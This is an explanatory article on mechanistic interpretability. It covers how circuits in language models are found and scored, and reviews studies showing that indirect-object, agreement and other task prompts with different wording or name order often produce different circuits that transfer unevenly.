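# What counts as a task in mechanistic interpretability: human-defined and model-centred answers

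## What do interpretability researchers mean by a task and a circuit?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by working out the computation inside it. In most of its work on language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, a researcher picks a task, which is something the model can do, such as making a verb agree with its subject. The researcher then looks for the circuit, the small part of the network that performs the task.

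A person decides what belongs to a task by assembling prompts, the texts that the model receives as input. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, describe a task as a human-defined concept with no formal specification, represented by a dataset of inputs and correct outputs. A human-defined task in this sense is a set of prompts that people judge to pose the same problem. Whether the model processes all of them in the same way is a separate, empirical question. The usual tools are badly suited to answering it because of how researchers get from a set of prompts to a circuit.

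### The model as a graph

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary on how well it would fit next. These scores are called logits, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns them into probabilities. Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token position and updates these vectors layer by layer, using two kinds of component. Attention heads carry information between positions, so a head can bring a name from the beginning of a sentence to its end. MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks process each position separately.

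Attention heads and MLP blocks both read from a shared channel, the residual stream, and add their outputs back to it. The stream is therefore a running sum, and the input to a late component contains the separate contributions of all the components before it. This lets researchers draw the model as a graph. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) treat the heads and MLP blocks as nodes and draw an edge from each node to every later node, because the later node receives the earlier one's output as part of its input. GPT-2 small, the 2019 model that interpretability researchers have studied most, has 144 heads, 12 MLP blocks and, counted this way, 32,491 edges.

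A circuit is a subgraph of this graph that connects the input to the logits and reproduces most of the model's behaviour on a set of prompts. The researcher chooses how fine-grained the graph is. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that nodes can also be single neurons, or can stand for one component at one token position, so the size of a circuit means little without the graph it comes from. A circuit also differs from a mechanism, which is the computation that the model carries out on a prompt. The circuit is the set of nodes and edges that a search procedure returned as an account of that computation, and more than one such set may capture it.

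### The original example: indirect objects

Much of the field's vocabulary goes back to *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object (the person who receives something), so the task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. A person could solve every sentence of this type with a short rule: list the names, cross out the one that occurs twice, and say the one that remains.

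Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 prompt templates, which are fixed sentence patterns with slots, such as "Then, B and A went to the PLACE. B gave a OBJECT to A". A program fills A and B from a list of 100 English first names and the other slots from a short list of common words. B is the subject, who gives the object, and A is the indirect object. Each template comes in two name orders. The sentence about Mary and John has the order ABBA (Mary, John, John, then the answer, Mary). Swapping the first two names gives the order BABA, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is still "Mary", and few readers would say the problem had changed.

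Wang and colleagues measured the model's performance by the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A difference of zero means that the model gives the two names equal probability. Across 100,000 generated sentences, GPT-2 small's average difference was 3.56, and it gave the right name the higher logit 99.3 percent of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

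The circuit they found has 26 attention heads, and its main parts follow the short rule fairly closely. "Duplicate token heads" respond to a name that has already appeared. At the end of the sentence, "S-inhibition heads" (S for subject) draw attention away from that name, and "name mover heads" copy the remaining name to the output. To test this account, the researchers neutralised every head outside the circuit by fixing it at its average value over sentences with three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by 0.46, to 87 percent of its value in the full model.

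The study reported some gaps and complications. When the researchers disabled all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent, because other heads compensated. They did not work out what the MLP blocks contribute. They also had to compute their averages separately for each template, since the same token position can hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another. So templates already affected the method in 2022, although the study reported one circuit for all of them and for both name orders.

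GPT-2 small was orders of magnitude smaller than the leading models even then, so the finding is best read as part of the field's history. The IOI task, however, is still one of the standard test cases, as are the two tasks that follow.

### Clean and corrupted prompts

To find out what a component contributes, researchers compare the model's behaviour on each original prompt, called the clean prompt, with its behaviour on a corrupted prompt that removes or changes the cue for the answer but little else. For IOI, Hanna and colleagues replace the second "John" with a third name such as "Sally". No name then occurs twice, and "Mary" and "John" become about equally likely.

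Subject–verb agreement works in a similar way. The prompt "The keys on the cabinet" needs a plural verb, and changing "keys" to "key" makes the singular correct instead. Such sentences often come from Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021), *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, which contains pairs of sentences that differ only in the form of the main verb, known as minimal pairs. The greater-than task comes from Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*. Its prompts give the year in which something began and break off halfway through the year in which it ended, so any later pair of digits is correct. The corrupted version changes the last two digits of the start year to "01", which removes nearly all of the constraint. Hanna, Liu and Variengien found a circuit in GPT-2 small that kept 89.5 percent of the model's performance.

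| Task | Clean prompt | Correct next token | Corrupted prompt | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary | When Mary and John went to the store, Sally gave a drink to | Logit of "Mary" minus logit of "John" |
| Subject–verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet | are, have | The key on the cabinet | Probability of plural verbs minus probability of singular verbs |
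| Greater-than | The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17 | 42 to 99 | The war lasted from the year 1701 to the year 17 | Probability of 42–99 minus probability of 00–41 |

The three labels cover very different amounts of variety. Greater-than, in its original form, has a single template with 120 possible nouns. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) lists 15 sentence patterns for subject–verb agreement, each with a singular and a plural version. In some patterns the verb agrees with the first noun, as in "The keys on the cabinet", while in others it agrees with the last, as in "The farmers that the clerk", where the next verb agrees with "clerk". Grammarians have good reason to class both as agreement, but a model would have to use information from different positions in the sentence to get them right.

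The choice of corrupted prompt also partly defines the task. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of an IOI corruption that swaps a name for a random one. The circuit then has to account for the model's preference for "Mary" over a random name, which is different from accounting for how the model produces "Mary". *MIB* makes the same point about the choice of metric. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes paired prompts as the dominant set-up, but objects that the resulting circuit depends on how someone designed the pairs. It proposes a method that finds circuits without corrupted prompts.

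### Scoring the edges

Activation patching is the direct way to score an edge using prompt pairs. The researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt and stores the value that each edge carries. The researcher then runs the model on the clean prompt, overwrites one edge with its stored value, and records how much the metric changes. If overwriting the edge lowers the logit difference from 4 to 1, the edge matters a good deal for this prompt, but if the difference only falls to 3.9, the edge hardly matters.

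But this takes a lot of computation. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) puts it at two runs of the model per edge and per prompt, or about 65 million runs for GPT-2 small and 1,000 prompts. Conmy and colleagues automated the search with ACDC, an algorithm that works backwards from the output and removes each edge if patching it changes the result by less than a set threshold. On the greater-than task, it kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges. ACDC still needs a new run of the model for each edge it tests.

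Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the repeated runs with an estimate. Their method is edge attribution patching, or EAP. It relies on the gradient, which gives the rate at which the metric changes when the value on an edge changes slightly. Multiplying that rate by the full change from clean to corrupted gives the edge's attribution score:

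$$s(e) = (z'_e - z_e)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_e}$$

Here $z_e$ is the value on edge $e$ for the clean prompt, $z'_e$ is the value on the same edge for the corrupted prompt, and $L$ is the metric. Scoring all the edges takes only two forward runs and one backward pass, which computes the gradients.

When Syed and colleagues tested EAP on a small model completing Python documentation, its scores only weakly matched the true patching scores (an R² of 0.27) and overstated the effect of an edge by about a factor of two. EAP still beat ACDC overall at recovering circuits that people had already found by hand.

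EAP can underestimate an edge's importance because the gradient can be flat at the clean prompt even when a larger change to the edge would have a large effect. Hanna and colleagues address this with EAP-IG (IG stands for integrated gradients), which averages the gradient at several points on the straight line between the corrupted and the clean input. Five points are enough in practice. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, plain EAP returned completely unfaithful circuits until the researchers allowed it 1,000 edges, and EAP-IG did not have this problem. EAP-IG also did best on average among the methods that Mueller and colleagues compared in their benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants in a later competition built on that benchmark did well by combining several methods and by filtering out components whose contributions were unstable.

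### From scores to a tested circuit

All of these methods score one edge on one prompt pair. To get a circuit for a task, researchers take the mean over the whole dataset of $n$ pairs,

$$\bar{s}(e) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(e; x_i),$$

rank the edges by the size of the result, and keep the top of the list. Rai and colleagues describe the usual stopping rule as the smallest set of top-ranked edges that passes a target, generally 80 percent faithfulness, on prompts held back for testing. Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits with 1 to 2 percent of the model's edges and at least 85 percent faithfulness.

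Faithfulness is the share of the full model's behaviour that the circuit recovers. To measure it, the researcher runs the model on clean prompts while every edge outside the circuit carries its corrupted value. The common formula is

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the metric, $G$ the full model, $C$ the circuit and $\varnothing$ the empty circuit, in which every edge carries its corrupted value. Suppose the corruption reverses the answer, so that the second half of the sentence reads "Mary gave a drink to" and the model ought to say "John". The full model has a logit difference of 4 on the clean prompts, and the empty circuit has −4. If the circuit reaches 2.8, then f = (2.8 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 6.8 / 8 = 0.85. With a corruption like "Sally", the empty circuit would sit near 0, and a circuit that reached 2.8 would score only 0.70. A faithfulness figure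 is therefore hard to interpret without the corrupted prompts behind it. The 87 percent from the 2022 study is a simpler ratio, with no empty circuit subtracted, and does not belong on the same scale.

The score can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Some heads in GPT-2 small make the right answer less likely, so a circuit that omits them may perform better than the full model and score above 1. The score also depends on how many edges the researcher keeps, so Mueller and colleagues measure it at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 percent of the edges to all of them, and use the area under the curve of score against circuit size.

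A different measure serves to compare two circuits with each other. Edge overlap, or the Jaccard index, is the number of edges that both circuits contain divided by the number that appear in at least one:

$$J = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}$$

If two circuits of 100 edges each share 60 edges, they contain 140 different edges in total, so J = 60 / 140, or about 0.43. The index is well below one half even though each circuit shares 60 percent of its edges with the other. Two random selections of 5 percent of a model's edges would have an index of only about 0.03. Hanna and colleagues warn against using overlap as a substitute for faithfulness, because it matters which edges the circuits share. For example, the edge from the input to the first MLP block is often crucial.

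### The assumption inside the average

Averaging an edge's scores over prompts reduces noise if the model handles all the prompts alike, but it can produce a misleading circuit if the model handles them differently. Suppose half of a dataset is ABBA prompts and half is BABA prompts. If one edge scores 2 on the ABBA prompts and 0 on the BABA prompts, and a second edge does the reverse, both average 1 and enter the circuit, even though no single prompt needs both. An edge that scores +1 on one half and −1 on the other averages 0 and drops out, although it affects the model's output on every prompt.

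Rai and colleagues trace this to the workflow. Averaging treats every example as an instance of the same computation, no step checks that assumption, and the procedure can only return one circuit. Conmy and colleagues sensibly advise choosing a clearly defined behaviour, because a mixture of circuits is harder to interpret. Mueller and colleagues phrase each arithmetic problem in six ways to isolate behaviour that is robust to wording. But averaging over all six still produces one list of edges, whether or not the phrasing changes the model's computation.

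People judge which prompts belong to the same task. Wu and colleagues informally describe a task as a collection of prompts that a person could answer with a single algorithm. For IOI, that algorithm is to strike out the repeated name, which a person can do without noticing whether the names are in ABBA or BABA order. The standard workflow assumes that the model also processes every prompt in a task the same way, but Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) report in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* that GPT-2 small processes ABBA and BABA prompts differently.

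## Do differently worded prompts for one task produce different circuits?

Differently worded prompts for one task often produce different circuits in the small models studied so far. But many changes of wording leave the circuit largely intact, and the changes that matter can differ between models. The evidence comes mainly from three studies that compare circuits edge by edge. Méloux and colleagues paraphrased whole datasets and found one circuit per dataset. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task. Franco and colleagues traced circuits for single prompts from a set of 3,000 IOI prompts, using a method that needs no corrupted prompts.

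### Variation without a change of wording

Two circuits for the same task can differ for reasons unrelated to wording. Attribution scores are estimates from a limited sample of prompts, so an edge near the cut-off can enter or leave the circuit when the sample changes. Méloux and colleagues measured this effect in GPT-2 small and in two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a more recent model from Meta. They bootstrapped each dataset, redrawing prompts at random with replacement so that some repeated and others dropped out, and ran EAP-IG again on every redrawn set. The circuits had a mean overlap of only 0.561, although every prompt came from the same original dataset. When they generated new datasets instead, the mean was 0.790.

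So an overlap of 0.56 between the circuits for two templates would not by itself show that the wording caused the difference. To show that, we also need to know how much circuits vary when the wording stays the same. An effect of wording is easier to detect when this background variation is small, and Wu and colleagues reduced the variation by changing the scoring method.

Their replacement for EAP-IG is CEAP, or conductance-based edge attribution patching. It computes gradients at the same points between the corrupted and the clean prompt but combines them differently. For a single number $a$ on an edge, with $K$ steps and gradient $g_k$ at step $k$, the scores are

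$$I_{\text{EAP-IG}} = (a_K - a_0)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k, \qquad I_{\text{CEAP}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1} - a_k).$$

An edge carries many such numbers, and its score is their sum. EAP-IG multiplies the total change by the average gradient, which treats $a$ as changing at a constant rate. In a real network, most of the change in $a$ may happen within a few steps. CEAP therefore weights each gradient by how much $a$ changed during that step, which gives a quantity called conductance.

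In a proof, Wu and colleagues use a small example in which the two methods rank two edges differently. They divide the path into three equal stretches. The value on edge A rises by 1/3, then 1, then 1/3, and the metric changes by 1, 0 and 1 per unit of that rise, so edge A adds 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3 to the metric. The value on edge B rises by 1 in every stretch and the metric always changes by 1/3 per unit, so edge B adds 1. EAP-IG scores edge A at 5/3 × 2/3 = 10/9 and edge B at 3 × 1/3 = 1, so it wrongly ranks A above B. CEAP scores them at 2/3 and 1, which match what they add.

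The proof shows that when the output is a simple sum of branches, CEAP always ranks them by the size of their effect, while EAP-IG sometimes does not. The residual stream is such a sum, but later layers transform it nonlinearly. Patching the edges outside the circuit also takes the model off the path along which the method computed the scores. These two differences may be why CEAP's circuits were not consistently more faithful than EAP-IG's.

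However, CEAP's circuits were either more stable than EAP-IG's or about as stable when the sample of prompts changed. Wu and colleagues tested GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, and two models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open models built for research. They drew four samples of 1,000 from about 10,000 prompts per task, found a circuit for each sample, and calculated the overlap between each pair of circuits, keeping the templates separate. Both methods used 200 steps, far more than the five that Hanna and colleagues had found sufficient.

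### One circuit per prompt

To test the effect of templates, Wu and colleagues ran CEAP separately on each of 1,000 prompts per task, drawn from the task's various templates. They did not average over prompts, so nothing in the procedure favoured a common circuit. The tasks were subject–verb agreement, IOI and greater-than, and the models were GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M.

They compared the prompts in two ways. First, they ranked all edges for each prompt by the absolute value of their scores and fed the rankings to UMAP, an algorithm that draws a two-dimensional map with similar items close together. This method needs no cut-off between edges inside and outside the circuit, but distances on the map only roughly reflect similarity. Second, they gave every prompt a circuit of the same size and calculated the overlap for every pair, nearly half a million pairs. They chose a size at which faithfulness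 differed from 1 by less than 0.2 on average.

For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges between groups. The map showed the same two groups. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the low overlap between groups, because it would also have lowered the overlap within them.

But this is also evidence that circuits stay similar across many changes of wording, because the singular and plural versions of the 15 sentence patterns formed two broad groups rather than 30 small ones. Four of the patterns repeat the word order of another, so there is slightly less variety than the count suggests. The groups may differ in the position of the noun that determines the verb, since attention heads have to carry forward whether that noun is singular or plural only when it is not already at the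 end of the prompt. If so, the groups reflect a difference in grammatical structure that a linguist would also recognise, which "wording" describes only loosely.

In one pair of agreement prompts, the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" had 712 edges, and the circuit for "The teachers the parent" had 754. They shared 164 edges, an overlap of 0.126. Two random selections of those sizes from the graph of GPT-2 small would share about 16. So the circuits are mostly different, but they share many more edges than chance would produce.

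The evidence from the other two tasks is weaker. Wu and colleagues conclude from all their plots that different templates engage different circuits, but their Greater-than data has only one sentence pattern, so it cannot be used to test the effect of wording. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the circuits missed the faithfulness target even at 6,000 edges, nearly a fifth of the graph. At that size, two random selections of edges would have an overlap of about 0.10, and many of the selected edges probably contribute little.

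The IOI circuits may have missed the target because of how faithfulness is calculated, rather than because they lacked important edges. If the full model barely responds to the change from the corrupted to the clean prompt, the divisor in the faithfulness formula is close to zero and the score can be extreme. On one agreement prompt, a circuit of 31 edges came within 0.27 of the ideal faithfulness score, but a larger circuit missed it by around 80. Wu and colleagues found that such extreme scores usually result from the small divisor, and a few of them can dominate an average over 1,000 prompts.

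### Tracing a circuit without corrupted prompts

Each template in the template experiment had its own corrupted prompts, so differences between circuits could in principle come from how the researchers built the prompt pairs. ACC++ (ACC stands for attention-causal communication), the method of Franco and colleagues, avoids this problem because it needs only one run of the model on the original prompt. It is used to find the information that causes each attention head to attend where it does.

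When a head updates one token, the destination, it gives a score to every token it can draw on, the sources:

$$A'_{ds} = x_d^{\top}\,\Omega\,x_s$$

Here $x_d$ and $x_s$ are the residual-stream vectors of the destination and the source, and $\Omega$ is a fixed matrix that comes from the head's weights. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits the matrix into simpler parts:

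$$\Omega = \sum_{k} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}$$

Each part works like a channel. It affects the score only if the destination vector points partly along the direction $u_k$ and the source vector partly along $v_k$, and the number $\sigma_k$ sets its strength. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 of these channels. For one head that attends from one token to another, ACC++ then goes through four steps:

1. It checks that the attention weight exceeds a threshold. For IOI, the threshold is 2.5 times the weight that each source would get if the head spread its attention evenly.
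2. It splits the residual-stream vector at the destination into the outputs of all earlier components.
3. It projects each of these outputs onto each of the head's directions. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal. A head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small has about 7,500 candidates.
4. It estimates, with integrated gradients, how much each candidate adds to the attention weight. It then removes candidates, starting with the highest estimate, until the weight drops below the threshold. The removed candidates are the signals that it records as causes of the head's attention.

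ACC++ does the same for the source side, removing a candidate from all source tokens at once because these tokens compete for the head's attention. To build a circuit, it starts with the components that directly raise the logit of the correct answer and works backwards, tracing each head's attention to signals from earlier components until there is nothing left to trace. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the average circuit has 85 nodes and 154 edges.

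An edge in ACC++ is a signal that influences where a head attends, which differs from the edges that EAP-IG and CEAP score. The method does not trace what led an MLP block to write a signal, and Franco and colleagues chose the threshold by a rule of thumb. ACC++ is useful here as an independent check because it shares neither the corrupted prompts nor the definition of an edge with the other two studies.

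### Name order in one model, phrasing in another

The IOI dataset of Franco and colleagues combines 15 phrasings with the two name orders, ABBA and BABA, and has 100 prompts for each combination. The researchers traced a circuit for every prompt that a model answered correctly, and described each circuit as a list of edges, each with the direction it uses. Two circuits share an item only if the same two components are connected along the same direction in both. The distance between two circuits is 1 minus their Jaccard index.

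They then grouped the circuits by hierarchical clustering. The algorithm starts with each circuit in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters with the smallest average distance between them, which produces a tree. The algorithm is not given the templates, so its clusters would match them only if the circuits differed by template.

In GPT-2 small, the tree split cleanly into one ABBA cluster and one BABA cluster, and the circuits within each cluster did not clearly group by the 15 phrasings. In Pythia-160M, the circuits formed a larger number of small clusters that followed the phrasing, with little sign of a consistent division by name order. In Gemma-2 2B, a larger model from Google, ABBA and BABA circuits tended to separate, but the boundary was blurred and several clusters mixed both name orders and phrasings. This model's circuits did group by language in a four-language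 version of the task.

A template is therefore no more reliable than a task as a unit of analysis. Treating the 30 combinations as separate cases would draw many distinctions that GPT-2 small's circuits do not reflect, while for Gemma-2 2B even a single combination may be too broad to treat as one case.

The clusters also depend on how much detail the circuit descriptions include. When Franco and colleagues listed only the nodes, the templates were harder to tell apart. Adding the edges improved the separation, and adding the directions improved it further. GPT-2 small has 156 possible nodes, 10,296 possible edges by this method's count, and 658,944 possible combinations of edge and direction. Much of the difference between prompts is therefore in what the components pass to one another, which a list of the heads involved would miss.

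Circuits from distinct clusters can also be quite similar. For Pythia-160M, the researchers compared a typical circuit for prompts in which two people "were working at the" store with one for prompts in which they "were commuting to the" station. Most signals matched almost one to one. The main difference was that the second phrasing contains the word "to" twice, so its circuit used an extra head, head 5 in layer 4, to mark the later "to" as the one that introduces a recipient.

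### The same head with different input

In GPT-2 small, the split extends to the signals that reach head (9,9), a name mover head that does its copying in both name orders. Franco and colleagues picked the most typical circuit from each cluster and added up the signals reaching this head. They compared the totals using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and negative for vectors that point in broadly opposite directions. Between ABBA and BABA, the similarity was negative for signals on the destination side, at the final "to", and close to zero for those on the source side.

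A typical BABA prompt is "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". Four heads write a signal onto "Kelly" that the researchers describe as "second item in a parallel pair". The text that activates this signal most strongly includes a "y" after an "x" in computer code and the second of two numbered proteins. Head (8,6) writes a matching signal onto the final "to". The match makes head (9,9) attend more to "Kelly" and less to "Jack", and the head copies "Kelly" to the output.

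This route is not available in the typical ABBA prompt, "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", because the right answer is the first name of the pair. Here head (9,9) receives signals with vaguer descriptions, such as tokens that complete a sequence or that mirror an earlier element in a parallel structure. In both prompts, however, five MLP blocks mark the indirect object as a proper noun, and a matching signal on "to" helps head (9,9) find it.

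The verbal descriptions are the least secure part of this account. Franco and colleagues had the language model Gemini 3 Flash write the descriptions for these two prompts, and another model, Claude, helped reduce the full graphs to their most important paths. In a larger automated check, descriptions passed a statistical test for 63 percent of the signals in GPT-2 small, 50 percent in Pythia-160M and 31 percent in Gemma-2 2B. To pass, a description only had to fit the passages that activate a signal better than it fitted random ones. The researchers call the interpretations suggestive. The negative similarity at head (9,9) comes directly from the signals and does not depend on the descriptions, although it too rests on one typical circuit per cluster.

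### Why paraphrasing seemed to change so little

Méloux and colleagues report a mean overlap of 0.799 for circuits from paraphrased datasets, compared with 0.561 for bootstrapping, in both their October 2025 preprint and the version revised for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. On these figures, paraphrasing the prompts changes the circuit less than resampling them at random. Wu and colleagues cite the paper for the observation that paraphrased prompts can yield "dramatically different" circuits, but the average differences it reports are much milder.

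However, the bootstrap average covers eight combinations of model and task, while the paraphrase average covers only five. The revised version includes detailed results, so the five shared combinations can be compared.

| Task and model | Overlap, bootstrapped datasets | Overlap, newly generated datasets | Overlap, paraphrased datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
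| Greater-than, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Mean of the five | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The gap between bootstrapping and paraphrasing is even wider on the shared combinations, so uneven averaging does not explain the mild result. One of the omitted cases is subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the overlap was 1.00 under both kinds of resampling, probably because the circuit for this task consisted of a single edge in nearly every setting that Méloux and colleagues tried.

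Bootstrapping also makes a poor baseline here. For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, the bootstrapped circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 66 percent of prompts, compared with 15 percent for circuits from newly generated datasets and 16 percent for circuits from paraphrased ones. Redrawing prompts from a fixed dataset should not have such a large effect, so the original dataset probably differed from the generated ones in some other way. The newly generated datasets are the fairer baseline, and paraphrasing clearly lowered the overlap relative to them in only one case, greater-than in the base Llama model.

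A more promising explanation is that Méloux and colleagues computed one circuit for each whole dataset. Suppose two datasets each contain ABBA and BABA prompts in equal parts but phrase them differently. If name order determines which edges a model uses, the two datasets will have nearly the same average scores, even though each mixes two distinct circuits. Single-prompt circuits reveal such differences but may also exaggerate them. The revised version compares EAP with exact patching on individual prompts in GPT-2 small, and finds that EAP scores for an edge vary more across prompts, relative to their mean, than exact patching scores do. That comparison did not include CEAP, so it is unclear how much the problem affects the template experiment.

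Circuit size may matter too. Méloux and colleagues began with the 30 highest-scoring edges and added more only until a path connected the input to the output. Their standard IOI circuit for GPT-2 small had 20 edges, while the single-prompt circuits in the template experiment had hundreds or thousands. Different phrasings could well share the 20 highest-scoring edges and differ in the lower-scoring ones.

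The paraphrase test by Méloux and colleagues is weak support for the claim that rewording changes circuits dramatically. They did not paraphrase the subject–verb agreement prompts, because a grammar-based program generated them, and they restricted that dataset to prompts of the form "The worker" and "The workers". It could not have shown the two groups of templates that Wu and colleagues found. For IOI, phrasing hardly affects the circuits in GPT-2 small, so the overlap of 0.89 in that model is about what the clusters of Franco and colleagues predict, provided that the paraphrases kept the name order. This is hard to check because Méloux and colleagues do not explain how they produced the paraphrases. They also did not test Pythia-160M, the model in which phrasing does matter. Overall, the three studies conflict less than the headline averages suggest.

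### What a comparison of edges can establish

Overlap depends on the researcher's choices as well as on the model. On the same IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues ran the usual form of EAP-IG, which interpolates between inputs, and a variant that interpolates between internal activations. The resulting circuits had 20 and 5 edges and shared only one, yet they gave a different answer from the full model on similar shares of prompts, 11 and 10 percent. For the greater-than task, they varied all the settings together and obtained 330 circuits. Of the model's 32,491 edges, 464 appeared in at least one circuit, and only 7 appeared in more than 80 percent of the circuits. An overlap figure therefore means little outside the study that produced it. Wu and colleagues and Franco and colleagues each applied one procedure to all the templates, so changes of settings cannot explain the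 groups they found.

Circuits can also overlap heavily without being accurate. When Méloux and colleagues replaced the corrupted prompts with strong random noise, the circuits became more similar from run to run but reproduced the model's behaviour poorly.

The index also doesn't measure how much each difference matters. In the typical BABA circuit for GPT-2 small, head (3,2) receives nearly the same signals as head (4,7) does in the typical ABBA circuit. A comparison of edges counts this as a difference, though the two heads may well do the same job. A comparison of nodes can have the opposite problem. It would count head (9,9) as common to both circuits, even though the head's input changes.

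The structural evidence is strong enough to reject the idea that one circuit serves every prompt in a task, at least for agreement and IOI in GPT-2 small and for IOI in Pythia-160M. Wu and colleagues also argue that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, because the number of possible templates is unlimited. Edge overlap can't settle that question, because circuits that share few edges might carry out the same computation, and a circuit from one template might still reproduce the model's behaviour on another. To find out, researchers have to run the circuit on prompts that weren't used to discover it.

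## Does a circuit found on one version of a task explain another version?

A circuit found on one version of a task often fails to explain another version, but the failure is rarely mutual. The main evidence comes from Rai and colleagues, who tested 136 pairs of task variants in three models. A task variant keeps the relation between the input and the correct answer but changes the wording, the complexity or the subject matter. In 43 pairs, each circuit did about as well on the other variant's prompts as the circuit found on those prompts. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 pairs neither did.

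### Why transfer is a stronger test than overlap

Researchers test transfer by finding a circuit on one variant of a task and measuring its faithfulness on prompts from another. If the circuit stays faithful, it transfers. Edge overlap can't show whether a circuit transfers because it counts all edges equally.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two pairs of circuits had similar overlap but differed in how well one circuit worked on the other's task. The circuits for sums in digits and sums in words had an overlap of 0.35, and the digit circuit scored 1.00 on the worded sums, compared with 0.97 for the circuit found on those sums. The IOI circuits for people's names and for letters ("Person X") had an overlap of 0.38, but the name circuit scored only 0.78 on the letter prompts, compared with 0.92 for the letter circuit.

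Hanna and colleagues had earlier found a similar problem when comparing tasks in GPT-2 small. Their circuits for naming a thing's category (diamonds are gems) and for naming a capital city's country had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capital-city task, but the capital-city circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on the category task. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it could not have been used to predict both scores. The category circuit was much larger, which probably helped it. Rai and colleagues removed that advantage by giving all circuits the same share of the model's edges.

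### The 136 pairs

Their four tasks were IOI, entity binding, addition and sequence completion. An entity-binding prompt lists which object is in which box, and the model has to name the object in one of them, as in "The lamp is in box D, the coin is in box K. Box D contains the". In sequence completion, the model has to continue a repeating list of names. The models were GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

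Rai and colleagues wrote 32 task variants along three axes. Complexity is the number of people, boxes or numbers in the prompt. Syntax includes name order, active or passive voice, the phrasing of a sum and the position of the queried box in the list. Domain is the vocabulary, for example colours instead of letters as box labels. They paired only variants that differed along a single axis. For each variant they ran EAP-IG on 600 prompts and kept the top 5 percent of edges, about 1,600 in GPT-2 small and roughly 50,000 in the two larger models.

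They then compared two circuits on the same 200 held-back prompts. For a transfer from variant $i$ to variant $j$, the shortfall is

$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j),$$

where $f$ is faithfulness, $C_i$ and $C_j$ are the circuits found on the two variants, and $D_j$ is the test set of variant $j$. The transfer fails if the shortfall is larger than a noise floor. To estimate the floor, the researchers bootstrapped a variant's test prompts twice and recorded the difference between the two faithfulness scores. They repeated this 2,000 times and took the value that 95 percent of the differences stayed below. The median floor was 0.056. They dropped a 137th pair because its floor was about 1.22, far too high for any shortfall to exceed.

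The floor accounts for chance variation in the test prompts but not in the prompts used to find the circuit. Variation in those prompts has a large effect, since two circuits found on separate halves of the same variant's data had an overlap of only 0.58. Some of the failures may therefore come from an unlucky sample of prompts used to find the circuit.

| Task | Models tested | Both directions transfer | One direction transfers | Neither transfers |
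|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | All three | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | Llama, Qwen | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | Llama | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | All three | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding dominates the totals because its seven list lengths and eight positions produce so many combinations. Of the other 35 pairs, 15 transfer in both directions, 16 in one direction and 4 in neither.

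Addition and sequence completion had no two-way failures. The nine sequence pairs are a narrow test, because they varied only how much of the repeated pattern the model has to match. On the addition task, no circuit fell more than about 0.03 short on another variant. Two addition pairs still count as one-way failures, because the noise floors were so low that even a trivial shortfall counted.

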